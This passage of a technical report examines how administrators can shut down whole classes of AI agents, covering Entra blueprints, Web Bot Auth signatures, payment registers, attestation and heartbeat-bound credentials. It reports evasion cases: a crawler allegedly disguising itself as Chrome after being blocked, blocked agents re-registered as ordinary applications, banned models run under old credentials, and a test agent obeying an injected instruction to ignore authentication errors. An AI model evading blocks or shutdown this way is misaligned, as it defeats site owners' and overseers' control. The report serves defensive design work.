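Existing tokens usually expire within an hour, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026). Agents' tokens may expire sooner. In one of Compass Security's tests, Entra gave an agent a token that lasted almost ten minutes (599 seconds), but this is a single observation, and administrators can change token lifetimes. After an administrator disables a blueprint, some agents will therefore probably keep working for at least several minutes and perhaps for an hour. The delay is similar when an issuer of one-hour certificates stops renewing them.

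Microsoft has a faster mechanism called continuous access evaluation, in which a service reacts to events such as an account being disabled without waiting for the token to expire. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses a Microsoft post of 26 August about using it for programs. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, so a token for any other service would still work until it expired.

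Even at Graph, it is unclear whether disabling a blueprint would cut off its agents at once. Microsoft lists disabling a service principal, a program's local account, as a trigger for instant revocation. But the blueprint principal and the agent identity are separate service principals, and the token belongs to the agent, so disabling the blueprint principal might not count as disabling the agent. To be certain, an administrator could disable the most dangerous agents individually as well as their blueprint.

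### Four ways to stop agents

Entra gives administrators four main ways to stop agents without deleting anything.

| Action | Who can take it | What stops | What keeps running | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one agent | Agent ID Administrator, or the agent's owner or sponsor | That agent | All other agents from the same blueprint | An owner or administrator enables the agent |
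| Disable a blueprint in one tenant | Agent ID Administrator in that tenant | All the blueprint's agents in that tenant | The blueprint's agents in other tenants | An administrator enables the blueprint |
| Disable a blueprint in all tenants | Administrator or owner at the publisher, or Microsoft | All the blueprint's agents everywhere | Agents from the publisher's other blueprints | Whoever has the necessary rights reactivates it |
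| Block all agent identities by policy | Conditional Access Administrator | All agent identities in one tenant | Agents registered as ordinary applications | An administrator switches the policy off |

A sponsor is the person responsible for an agent's purpose and continued use, and need not be a technical expert. Sponsors can disable their agents but cannot enable them again, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) from EntraDiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. If a sponsor disables the wrong agent, it stays out of service until an owner or administrator enables it again.

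Disabling one agent does little against a hostile operator who controls its blueprint, because the operator could create a replacement. The blueprint principal has the right to create new agents, and the only way to remove that right is to disable the principal or remove it from the tenant. The replacement would not automatically get permissions that an administrator had granted only to the old agent, but it would inherit any that belonged to the whole blueprint.

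The Disable button on a blueprint's page acts only on the blueprint principal in the administrator's own tenant. Microsoft's *View and manage agent identity blueprints in your tenant* describes a warning that existing agents will no longer be able to log in. A customer can disable an outside publisher's blueprint this way without the publisher's cooperation. This is closer to distrust than to revocation, because agents from the same blueprint keep working for every other customer.

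EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, in summaries written by AI, reports that Microsoft has added a "Disable in all tenants" option for multi-tenant blueprints, with a warning that related agents in other tenants may fail. The option appears to correspond to deactivating an application, which an owner or a Cloud Application Administrator can do from the tenant where the application is registered. A publisher could therefore stop a customer's agents without the customer having any part in the decision.

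Owners can also reactivate an application, so Microsoft advises administrators who want it to stay off to remove the other owners first. Otherwise an owner who disagreed with the decision, or someone who had taken over an owner's account, could undo it. Microsoft can also disable a blueprint for suspicious, abusive or malicious activity, or for a breach of its services agreement. For applications in general, disabling one takes effect in every tenant. This lets Microsoft stop a whole class of agents even if their publisher objects.

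**All agent identities.** Conditional Access is Entra's system of rules for deciding who gets a token. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* sets out three blocking policies that an administrator can combine:

- The first policy blocks agents that use their own identities.
- The second blocks the optional user accounts that let agents have mailboxes or join Teams channels.
- The third blocks people from signing in to agents and having agents act on their behalf.

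The first policy alone leaves a large gap because, according to EntraDiff, Entra applies the user's rules when an agent acts for a signed-in user, so a policy aimed at agent identities does not cover the request. A company that wants to stop all agent identities therefore needs all three policies. The policies do not prevent employees from creating new agents, but those agents cannot get tokens while the policies are in force. The policies also require a paid licence, so a company without one would have to disable its blueprints one by one.

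Like disabling a blueprint, the policies take effect when tokens are issued, so an agent that already has a valid token may continue until the token expires. Some agents built with earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's tools for building agents, have ordinary application accounts instead of agent identities, so the policies may not cover them. Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID automatically in September 2026, which should make this group smaller.

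### Deletion takes longer to undo

Deleting a blueprint is more drastic than disabling it. Entra moves the blueprint to a recycle bin, then a background task does the same with its agent identities and their user accounts. Microsoft says this task may start hours or days later. The agents may stop working before then, because they depend on the blueprint for their login credentials, so the directory may still list agents that can no longer get tokens.

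An administrator who deletes the wrong blueprint has 30 days to restore it. If they restore the blueprint principal before the background task runs, the agents are unaffected. Once the task has run, somebody has to restore each of the blueprint's agents individually, up to 250 in one tenant, whereas enabling a disabled blueprint takes one click.

Deleted agents can also limit how many replacements can be created, because they may continue to count towards the limit of 250 until Entra removes them permanently, normally after 30 days. An administrator can free the space sooner by deleting them permanently, but then cannot restore any that turn out to be harmless. Microsoft recommends disabling agents during an investigation and deleting only blueprints that nobody will need again.

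### What Microsoft expects to break

Microsoft warns administrators that disabling agent identities may cause existing agents to fail. It can also affect Microsoft's own products, including Copilot Studio, Security Copilot and an agent that helps administrators improve their Conditional Access policies. Some features may fail without a clear error, leaving helpdesks and security teams to work out why. An administrator trying to contain an incident could lose tools that the security team uses to investigate it.

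Microsoft recommends running each of the three policies in report-only mode before enforcing it. In this mode, Entra records the requests the policy would have blocked but does not block them. If 150 of a company's 400 agents request tokens during a one-day trial, the log would show those 150, and the company could find out which jobs depend on them. The log would miss an agent that runs only at the end of the month, but a longer trial could include it.

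Harmful agents can keep acting during the report-only trial, so it is a poor first step in an emergency. A company can instead run the trial before anything goes wrong. It can also rehearse a smaller shutdown, because Microsoft allows Conditional Access policies to cover all the agents from a single blueprint. In report-only mode, such a policy would show which of those agents were in use without stopping any of them. Microsoft's instructions describe no trial mode for the Disable button, but they advise administrators to check the logs before using it.

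Microsoft warned in May 2026 that blocking agent identities might also push teams to build agents with generic application identities, which are harder to tell apart from other software. A developer whose agent was blocked could register the same program as an ordinary application, if they had permission. The agent would then no longer appear in the list of agents, and later blocks on agent identities would not affect it.

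Microsoft presents this as a possibility and gives no figures for how often it happens. In September, the Azure in China edition of Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* no longer contained the warning about teams. It still warned that Microsoft's own products might fall back to standard identities, without the tracking and controls designed for agents. A company might not notice this fallback because it requires no decision by a developer. A company could reduce both problems by checking for new application accounts after every block and giving teams a quick way to restart cleared agents.

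### The shared parent as a point of compromise

An administrator can stop 250 agents at once because they all depend on one parent blueprint, but the same dependence lets an attacker take over all 250. Datadog Security Labs pointed out in its June 2026 analysis that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can log in as every agent under it, in every tenant that uses it. With a working credential for the blueprint, an attacker can make the same token requests as the legitimate software and name any of the blueprint's agents, without breaking into the agents or the customers' systems.

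An ordinary application presents a smaller version of the same risk. An attacker who takes over an application that 20 companies use gets one identity in each company's tenant, or 20 in all. A full blueprint in the same 20 tenants would give the attacker 5,000 agent identities, each possibly with different permissions. Datadog Security Labs compared the danger to the Midnight Blizzard attack, in which intruders used a compromised application from one tenant to gain greater privileges in another.

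Compass Security tested who could carry out such a takeover. Of roughly 460 tests of different roles, permissions and actions, only 60 succeeded. But a blueprint's owner could make every change to it that the testers tried, as could any Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator. The owner may be an ordinary developer, because Microsoft makes whoever creates a blueprint its owner, and one setting lets any user in a tenant create blueprints.

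The damage depends on which permissions the agents hold. Microsoft forbids agents from holding some of the most powerful ones, but Compass Security could still assign 944 of the 1,041 permissions it tried. In one of its demonstrations, an owner's compromised account gained control of the whole tenant because an agent under the blueprint had permission to assign administrative roles.

Customers of an outside publisher cannot see or remove the credentials on the publisher's blueprint, as Datadog Security Labs explained in a follow-up in July. Sign-in logs can show what type of credential the blueprint has used, but they contain no sign of a stolen or newly added credential until somebody uses it. If the publisher is compromised, a customer can protect itself by disabling the blueprint in its own tenant, but this also stops every agent it has from that publisher.

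A less damaging option is for the publisher to remove only the attacker's credential and leave the legitimate one in place, so the agents continue to work. EntraDiff's *Troubleshoot Revoked Credentials* notes that tenant administrators or Microsoft can revoke credentials that an attacker has stolen or added. If the attacker stole the only credential the agents use, the publisher has to give their software a new one first or accept an interruption. The publisher must also secure any owner's account the attacker still controls, because the attacker could use it to add another credential.

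Datadog Security Labs advised customers to create their own local version of a publisher's blueprint where possible. With a local version, a break-in at the publisher would not give the attacker credentials for the customer's agents, but the publisher could no longer stop those agents by disabling its own blueprint. If all 20 companies followed the advice, stopping a faulty agent design would take 20 separate shutdowns. Local blueprints make sense for a company that worries more about a compromised publisher than about reacting too slowly itself. A small company with nobody watching its agents at night may prefer to accept the extra risk so that the publisher can stop them.

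Microsoft planned to reduce the need for class revocation by detecting suspicious agents and blocking them individually. But when Datadog Security Labs checked in July, Microsoft's documentation described all risk detections for agents as offline. Companies had to find the harmful agents by other means, and until they did, disabling the blueprint was the quickest way to contain a suspected fault in one kind of agent.

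### A blueprint does not identify the model

Blueprints group agents by design and publisher, not by underlying model. Microsoft lists fields for a blueprint's name, description, publisher and credentials, but none for the model, and no step of the token request involves it. If an operator switches an agent from v1 of a model to v2, the agent can keep its blueprint, identity and permissions, and Entra may have no record of the change.

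A blueprint can therefore include agents that don't use a faulty model and leave out others that do. Suppose a company has ten blueprints with 50 agents each, and 20 agents under each blueprint run v2, the faulty model. Disabling all ten blueprints would stop the 200 agents on v2, but also 300 that don't use it. Disabling only one would leave 180 agents on v2 running.

The class fits better when the fault lies in the agents' shared design, such as an instruction that makes every copy of an email agent forward confidential messages. It can also fit a platform such as Copilot Studio. Copilot Studio agents have their own blueprint, which Microsoft adds to tenants automatically, so an administrator could disable it if the fault were in the platform itself.

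A company could create a separate blueprint for each model version, but it would have to keep agents under the right blueprint after every upgrade. Labels would be easier to change. Entra lets administrators attach custom security attributes to agents and use them in Conditional Access policies. Simons gave the example of allowing only agents approved for human resources to reach that department's data. An administrator could likewise label agents "v1" or "v2" and block every agent labeled "v2".

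That would make label-based revocation work within one tenant, although agents acting on behalf of users would need a separate policy. The developer of v2 could not apply the block from outside, so each company would have to turn it on itself.

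## Key directories for web and shopping agents

Microsoft can stop an agent by refusing it a token, because the services the agent connects to already rely on Entra. Agents that browse or shop for people, however, visit websites whose owners may never have heard of the company running the agent. Websites have usually recognised such visitors by IP address or by the User-Agent, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy that text, and an IP address often identifies a cloud company rather than the business renting its servers.

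Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with signatures. A platform publishes its public keys in a key directory, a file on its own website, and its agents sign their web requests with the matching private keys. No CA has to certify the agents' keys. A site that checks the signatures relies only on the ordinary web certificate that protects its connection to the platform's website. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft, sets out the protocol.

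### One signed request

Suppose an agent on platform P wants to read a page at a shop that has never dealt with P. The exchange takes four steps:

1. The agent adds three lines to its request. They contain the address of P's directory, a description of the signature and the signature itself. The description lists what the signature covers, which key made it, and when it was created and expires.
2. The shop downloads the directory from a standard location on P's website, unless it already has a recent copy.
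3. The shop finds the key with the matching identifier, then checks the signature and its dates.
4. If the signature is valid, the shop applies its own policy for P. It can admit the request, limit how many requests P's agents may send, or refuse.

The signature in Meunier and Major's sample request is valid for 11,111 seconds, about three hours, and they recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The signature covers the shop's domain name but not the page, so anyone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. An agent can limit this risk by also signing the page's address and the type of request.

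A valid signature proves only that somebody with one of P's private keys signed the request, not that P is honest or that a customer approved a purchase.

The shop must also record which directory each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could visit once under their own address to get their key stored, then use that key to sign requests in P's name. P could not stop this by changing its own directory, because the shop would never check it. Meunier and Major therefore require the shop to look up the address and the key together.

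### Refusing every agent on a platform

If the hypothetical developer's 500,000 agents on platform P all sign with keys from one directory, the shop can refuse all of them by blocking the directory's address. The block takes effect from the next request because the shop does not have to wait for a revocation list from anyone else. It stops agents on both v1 and v2, but only at that shop.

P can withdraw a key everywhere by deleting it from the directory, but this is slower because sites keep copies. Meunier and Major's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day. If the copies expired at evenly spread times, half of the sites would still accept the deleted key 12 hours later. The protocol has no revocation mechanism, so it gives P no way to make those sites drop the key sooner. The delay matters most when somebody has stolen a key. If P signs requests on its own servers, it can stop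 its own agents faster by refusing to sign for them.

To withdraw a key, somebody has to publish a working directory without it. If a hosting company took P's directory offline instead, P's agents would keep working at sites that had already stored the keys. A site that cannot reach a directory must keep any keys it has stored, since otherwise a brief outage at P could shut out all of P's agents.

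A blocked platform can also set up a directory at a new address, or its agents can stop signing their requests. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest programs that want sites to recognise them. The effect of a removal depends on how each site treats visitors it does not recognise.

| Site's policy | Effect of removing platform P | How P's agents could return |
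|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone except blocked platforms | The site refuses requests signed under P's address | Sign under a new address, or stop signing |
| Test suspected bots unless their platform is on an approved list | P's agents have to pass the test | Pass for human visitors, or get a new address approved |
| Admit only agents from approved platforms | The site refuses all P's agents | Get a new address approved |

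The strictest policy, which requires every visitor to sign, suits a service built for agents, such as a special checkout. An ordinary shop that adopted it would lose its human customers.

A platform could make the classes smaller. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want sites to tell apart. The developer could publish one directory for v1 and another for v2, so that the shop could block only v1. The protocol doesn't require this, and the shop would have to trust the developer to sign each agent's requests with the right keys.

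### Approved lists

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format that anyone could use to publish a list of agent directories. When the publisher of a list deletes a platform, it can send a signed notice to every subscriber. Subscribers then download the list again to confirm the deletion. A single deletion could reach thousands of sites, but each site would still decide how to treat the deleted platform. The notices are optional, and the appendix that describes them is unfinished.

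The same draft defines a card on which a platform describes its agents. The card has fields for the agent's name, purpose, expected request rate and whether it obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells automated visitors what they may access. The card has no field for the model. The platform fills in the card itself, and sites must not treat the information on it as verified.

The lists already in use belong to companies that filter web traffic. Cloudflare's servers stand between its customers' websites and their visitors, so one decision by Cloudflare can affect many sites. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, last updated in July 2026, an operator must identify its bot honestly and must not abuse the access it gains. The operator can identify the bot through Web Bot Auth or a published list of IP addresses.

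Cloudflare removes services that breach its requirements from a global allowlist. Its examples of breaches include unpatched vulnerabilities, so a platform could lose its place for poor security alone. Removal changes a service's default treatment, but site owners who use Cloudflare can still set their own policies for AI bots.

Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes platforms where many people direct agents through the same service, which signs requests on their behalf. If one user's agent attacks a shop and Cloudflare removes the platform, the other users' agents will no longer be recognized either. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing information about the end user to the website, which could let the shop refuse that user and keep admitting the rest.

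Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a similar filter. AWS (2025) announced in November that its web firewall would automatically allow AI agents verified through Web Bot Auth. The protocol would not pass a removal by Cloudflare on to AWS, because Meunier and Major define no way for sites to share their opinions of an agent. The IETF's *WG Action* (2025) also excludes tracking bots' reputations from the working group's task.

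The IETF asked the group to avoid creating bottlenecks, and Cloudflare's list has already been criticised as one. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the programme centralised and curated. It reports that applicants need a minimum volume of traffic and that Cloudflare delists bots that go quiet until their traffic resumes. A small platform could therefore lose its listing without doing anything wrong. Cloudflare's dashboard does not show why an application failed, so operators have to contact support to find out.

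Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a standard. The IETF formed the working group in October 2025 and planned to submit finished specifications for approval in April 2026. At a meeting in November 2025, three participants objected to the drafts and wanted the group to define the problem first, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). In September 2026 Meunier and Major's protocol was still a working-group draft, months behind schedule. The October version of the proposal for shared lists was an individual draft that no working group had adopted.

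### Visa's and Mastercard's registers

Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October to help merchants recognise shopping agents. The protocol uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. The main difference is that Visa decides which agents to approve. According to VentureBeat, agents must pass vetting in Visa's Intelligent Commerce programme, and each approved agent receives its own signing key. Merchants check signatures against a directory of keys that Visa runs, according to the payments company Eco. According to Visa's notes to its sample code, each signature works only once, so a thief could not reuse a copied one. The minimum rules of Web Bot Auth do not prevent this reuse.

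If Visa deleted an agent's key from this directory, merchants would stop recognising the agent as approved once they had the updated directory. Deleting one key could affect a large class of agents, because a single approved "agent" may be a shopping assistant with many customers. Another assistant from the same developer, with a different key, would keep its approval unless Visa removed that key too.

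Removal would not necessarily stop the assistant from shopping. Eco describes the protocol as an identity layer that does not move money. A merchant that accepts orders from visitors it does not recognise could still accept the removed assistant's orders. The assistant would lose the advantages of recognition, such as a standard way to pass on a customer's details.

Visa's *From bot to buyer* invites merchants, their banks and content delivery networks (companies such as Cloudflare that deliver websites) to adopt the protocol. It counts more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, but a removal would affect only those that check agents' signatures.

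Mastercard announced a competing programme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. Developers must register their agents and have them verified before the agents can pay through it, and merchants can recognise registered agents through Web Bot Auth. Removing an agent from Agent Pay should therefore stop it from paying through the programme and from being recognised. Visa and Mastercard keep separate registers, so an agent removed from one could keep using the other until that company removed it too.

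### Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare withdrew recognition from Perplexity, whose AI service answers questions using information from websites. Corral, Singhal and colleagues gave Cloudflare's reasons in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still get their content even after they disallowed its programs in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

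Cloudflare tested this with newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. It barred all automated visitors in robots.txt and added rules to block Perplexity's declared programs. Perplexity still gave detailed answers when asked about the sites' contents. Corral and colleagues reported that after a block, requests arrived from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac, using changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. They attributed 3 to 6 million such requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million under its own name. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt disallowed it or it received a block page.

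Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to unrelated customers of BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud, and put Perplexity's own use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5% of the disputed traffic. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a person's question differs from crawling the web to build a database, and that blocking such fetches would create a "two-tiered internet" in which infrastructure companies decide which tools people may use.

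If Perplexity was right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare greatly overstated the scale of the problem. But that would not explain how Perplexity answered questions about pages on the test sites that its declared programs could not reach. Perplexity's argument about users' requests is a reason to ignore robots.txt, but it does not explain why a program would pose as Chrome after a site had blocked it. Cloudflare said it had identified the program using machine learning and network signals, but it did not publish enough detail for others to check its count.

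In response, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised program's characteristics to a rule that customers, including those on free plans, could use to block AI crawlers. Verified status had let Perplexity's programs crawl sites behind Cloudflare, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Delists And Blocks Perplexity From Crawling Websites*. Sites that relied on Cloudflare's list to exempt good bots would no longer exempt Perplexity.

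Removing Perplexity's verified status affected only the traffic sent under Perplexity's own name, because the disguised program had never used that status. By Cloudflare's own figures, Perplexity sent at least three openly identified requests for every disguised one. Some of the openly identified requests came from people asking about sites whose owners had no objection to Perplexity. Only the blocking rule could stop the disguised requests, and Corral and colleagues noted that customers who already blocked bots were protected before the change.

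Perplexity's service continued, and the removal had no direct effect on sites that did not use Cloudflare. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised program, Perplexity drew on other websites and gave less specific answers. No key was revoked, because Cloudflare recognised Perplexity's programs by their names and IP addresses. A platform that signed its requests could also be removed from the list, but its signatures would remain valid.

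It is unclear whether Perplexity later regained its verified status. A March 2026 copy of Cloudflare's *Bot reference* listed both of Perplexity's programs, and Cloudflare's policy page still named Perplexity-User as an example of an AI assistant in July. But the listing does not prove that the programs were verified, because Cloudflare also needs to identify bots that its customers want to block, and the example on the policy page may date from before the removal.

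### How far a removal reaches

Suppose platform P's agents use 1,000 shops. One filtering company protects 400 of them, another protects 200, and the remaining 400 check agents themselves. If the first company removes P, up to 400 shops can change their treatment of P's agents at once. Reaching the other 600 would take one decision by the second company and one by each of the 400 shops that check agents themselves. Until then, a harmful agent could move to a shop that still admitted it.

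Web Bot Auth also covers only websites intended mainly for people. The IETF excluded APIs and direct exchanges between agents from the group's work. An agent that a shop refuses on its website might therefore still place orders through the shop's API with an API key, unless the shop cancels that key too.

A key directory covers all of a developer's agents only when the developer runs them itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests by August 2025, so a site could refuse that agent by blocking OpenAI's directory. The block would not stop agents that other companies built on OpenAI's models, because those agents would sign with their own companies' keys, if they signed at all.

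Stopping one model version is harder still. A shop that wanted to refuse v2 would have to block both P's and Q's directories, which would also block the agents on v1. The same problem arises when each platform has one certificate issuer.

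## Two experiments in cutting off a branch of agents

Two research projects from 2026 measured how well a block on a whole class of agents works. Few of the designs described so far come with such measurements. The first project let an organisation refuse all the agents of a partner organisation, and the second stopped every agent below a parent agent. Neither gave a model version its own issuer, but the first also tested whether a check could catch an agent running on the wrong model, which any ban on a model version depends on.

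### Refusing a partner organisation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a federation in which every organisation runs its own CA, with no root above them. Organisations that want their agents to work together exchange CA public keys. Each CA can vouch only for its own organisation, so an attacker who took over one CA could create false agents only for that organisation.

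When an agent from another organisation sends a request, the receiving organisation checks the agent's key and certificate as usual. Each organisation also keeps its own revocation list and can distrust a whole partner by adding it to that list. If the 2,000 companies from the earlier example formed such a federation, any of them could block another's 500 agents with one entry, but only from its own systems.

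The test federation had eight simulated organisations, each with five agents that handled university business such as admissions and student records. The attack tests used two of the eight. In one attack, a compromised partner supplied onboarding material with a hidden payload. Nguyen and Husain tested each attack in 75 trials, running five wordings three times on each of five agent models. They added the checks one at a time, and a panel of five judge models voted on whether each attack had succeeded.

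| Checks in force | Trials that stopped a compromised partner | Trials that stopped a swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% |
| Identity (the agent's key) | 37% | 0% |
| Identity and trust (the certificate and the revocation list) | 93% | 0% |
| Identity, trust and attestation | 100% | 100% |

With no checks, the partner's attack still failed in 37% of trials, but only because the agent models did not comply with it. That figure would probably differ with newer models, because the five tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were much older than the leading models of late 2026. The revocation check is ordinary code, so it should work the same whichever model the agents use.

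The check stopped the attack in 70 of 75 trials (93%), fewer than might be expected when it simply refuses a partner. In four of the other five, all on the model Llama-3.1-8B, no judge returned a verdict, and Nguyen and Husain counted these as failures to stop the attack. The judges found that the attack succeeded in only one trial, which the paper does not explain. The rate rose to 100% when the researchers added attestation and ran all the trials again. Attestation is not aimed at this attack, so the rise probably reflects missing verdicts and chance more than extra protection.

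The experiment therefore gives good evidence that blocking a partner works once the receiving organisation has the block in place. It gives no evidence about revocation delay, because all eight organisations ran inside one program, where no revocation had to cross a network, and Nguyen and Husain did not build a way to distribute revocations.

The experiment also does not measure collateral shutdown. The agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks with no checks and 92% with all the checks on. But some of these tasks succeeded with required help from another organisation, so that organisation cannot have been on the revocation list. In this federation, only one agent in each organisation, the liaison, may contact other organisations. Refusing a partner would therefore cut off the work of all five of its agents, whichever one had caused the trouble.

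### Catching a swapped model

In another attack, someone secretly switched the agent that kept student records to a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The identity and trust checks never caught this, because the agent kept the same key and certificate. The agent's behaviour didn't reveal the switch either, because the new model did the job. The attestation check compared the running model with the approved one and caught the switch in all 75 trials.

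This matters for revocation by model because an operator could get around a ban on v2 by running v2 under a v1 credential. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing the identities of AI systems, likewise points out that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model.

The perfect score came from an easy version of the problem. The check ran in the same program as the agents and compared the two models directly, so nobody could give it a false answer. It also ran only when a request first entered the federation, and did not cover agents the request reached later.

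Nguyen and Husain have also released software that works across organisations, although their results do not come from it. The CA of the organisation running the agent records which model is approved in the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of the model currently running, and the receiving organisation checks this report against the token.

A match shows only that the agent runs the model its own organisation approved, so an agent on v2 would pass if that organisation had approved v2. To ban v2, the receiving organisation would need a separate rule refusing every token that names v2. The report also comes from the computer that runs the agent, so, like the CA's check in APKI, it offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

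### Evidence from hardware

Hardware attestation is meant to remove the need to trust the operator's computer. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A protected area of the processor computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. The verifier checks the signature using the chip maker's certificates, then looks for the hash on a list of expected values. An operator who controls the computer's operating system still cannot use it to forge the signed hash.

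The same method works for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and uses that hash for every later answer. A verifier could then refuse any agent whose report contained the hash of v2.

An operator with a copy of v2's weights could easily evade such a ban if the verifier only kept a list of forbidden hashes, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. The verifier would have to list the hashes it accepts and refuse all others, which would also exclude harmless customised models until somebody added their hashes.

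A hash also does not show what the model does. Imamura notes that it is only an identifier, and that for secret software the verifier depends on the developer to say which hash belongs to which product. The analysis leaves out physical attacks on the chip, which matter here because an operator who wanted to keep running a banned model might have the machine in its own building.

Many agents instead call a model that runs on its provider's servers. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test of a gateway, running in protected hardware, that forwards such calls and signs a record of each one. The gateway handled 30 live requests under the model name "gpt-5.5". Checking its evidence and setting up the encrypted connection each took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of sessions and happened only once per session, so the delay is no obstacle. But the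 record includes only the model's name, and a verifier would still have to trust the provider to run the right weights under that name. The record would also omit any calls the agent made outside the gateway.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

The other experiment dealt with agents that create other agents. After an operator shuts down a parent agent, the agents it created may carry on with credentials that remain valid for an hour. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that work only with a recent signed message from the parent, called a heartbeat. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and the children's credentials soon become useless.

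One request works as follows:

1. The parent signs the number of the current time period, for example every 10 seconds, and sends the result to its children.
2. A child that wants to use a service gets a fresh random number from the verifier. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The verifier checks that the heartbeat is recent and that the parent signed it.
4. The verifier checks that the child's credential belongs to that parent and that the child's own signature is valid.

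The verifier needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. This avoids the main difficulty with revocation lists, which is notifying every verifier. The verifier refuses the agent because it has received no recent heartbeat, so a verifier cut off from the network refuses the agent just as quickly as a connected one.

### How long a stopped branch can keep working

Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and verifiers accept heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, rounding the age down to whole 10-second periods. The parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00, and the operator shuts the parent down a moment later. From 12:00:30 until 12:00:40, verifiers count that heartbeat as three periods old and still accept it. At 12:00:40 it becomes four periods old and they refuse it, about 40 seconds after the shutdown.

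If the operator had instead shut the parent down at 12:00:09, just before the next heartbeat was due, the children would have had only 31 seconds left. The longest delay therefore occurs when the shutdown comes at the start of a period. The children then have the rest of that period plus the whole freshness window. If the verifier's clock is slow, it reaches the cut-off later by the same amount. This gives Deochake's limit:

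*revocation delay ≤ freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error*

If a clock is one second slow, the limit is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. In a test with these intervals and no clock error, Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds.

A one-hour token that nobody checks for revocation can keep working for up to 3,600 seconds, 90 times the worst case of 40 seconds with heartbeats. For a shutdown at a random moment, the average would be about 35 seconds with heartbeats and 30 minutes with tokens, a ratio of about 51. The advantage of heartbeats over APKI's 60-second target for new revocation lists is much smaller, but APKI's verifiers have to fetch those lists.

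These figures exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. If the operator needed 20 minutes to discover a harmful agent, heartbeats would reduce total exposure from as much as 80 minutes to just under 21.

### Tests on agents at work

Deochake tested the method on a tree of 49 agents with four levels: one root agent, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 agents below the workers. After the root agent stopped, verifiers refused all 48 others within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit for the test's settings. The lowest level lost access about as quickly as the level just below the root, so depth did not add to the delay.

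The verifier must check more signatures for a deeper tree. Checking only the agent's immediate parent would be unsafe, because a coordinator might keep running and sending heartbeats after the root had stopped. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), a later paper on a related problem, says the method stops whole hierarchies as long as its assumptions about timing and keys hold. Other researchers describe similar cascades without such tests. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *InterSAGE* that revoking a parent instantly invalidates all its descendants, but they leave performance measurements to later papers.

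In another test, five workers using GPT-4o-mini were calling tools continuously when their parent shut down. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the next 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they still made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, but none after that.

In a further test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. When the only safeguard was software that filters the agent's instructions and answers, the worker made 20 successful calls after its parent's shutdown. With heartbeats, the worker still obeyed the instruction, but all ten of its attempts failed because the service no longer accepted its credential.

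Shutting down the parent does not cut off the branch if somebody has stolen the parent's signing key, because the thief can keep signing heartbeats that verifiers cannot distinguish from real ones. Somebody then has to tell every verifier to delete the parent's public key, which requires a network connection and takes as long as any other revocation. Deochake recommends keeping the signing key in protected hardware. Heartbeats do limit the damage from a stolen child's key, because the thief loses access when the parent stops signing them.

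Heartbeats can also fail to arrive when nobody intends to revoke access. If delivery fails for 40 seconds, the verifier refuses requests even from honest agents. In a simulation with 100 agents, losing 10% of heartbeats at random caused only 0.15% of legitimate requests to fail, because an agent usually received another heartbeat in time. An interruption that affects every heartbeat at once is a much greater danger.

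Deochake suggests giving children some heartbeats in advance, which reduced the failure rate in the simulation to 0.01%. But heartbeats that keep a child running through an interruption would also keep it running after a revocation. A child that held heartbeats for the next three periods could use them after its parent stopped, which would lengthen the delay by up to 30 seconds unless verifiers were told to reject the parent's key.

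### If an issuer sent the heartbeats

Deochake tested parents that were themselves agents. The parent could instead be the issuer for a platform or a model version, but the experiment did not include such an issuer, so what follows is inference from the protocol.

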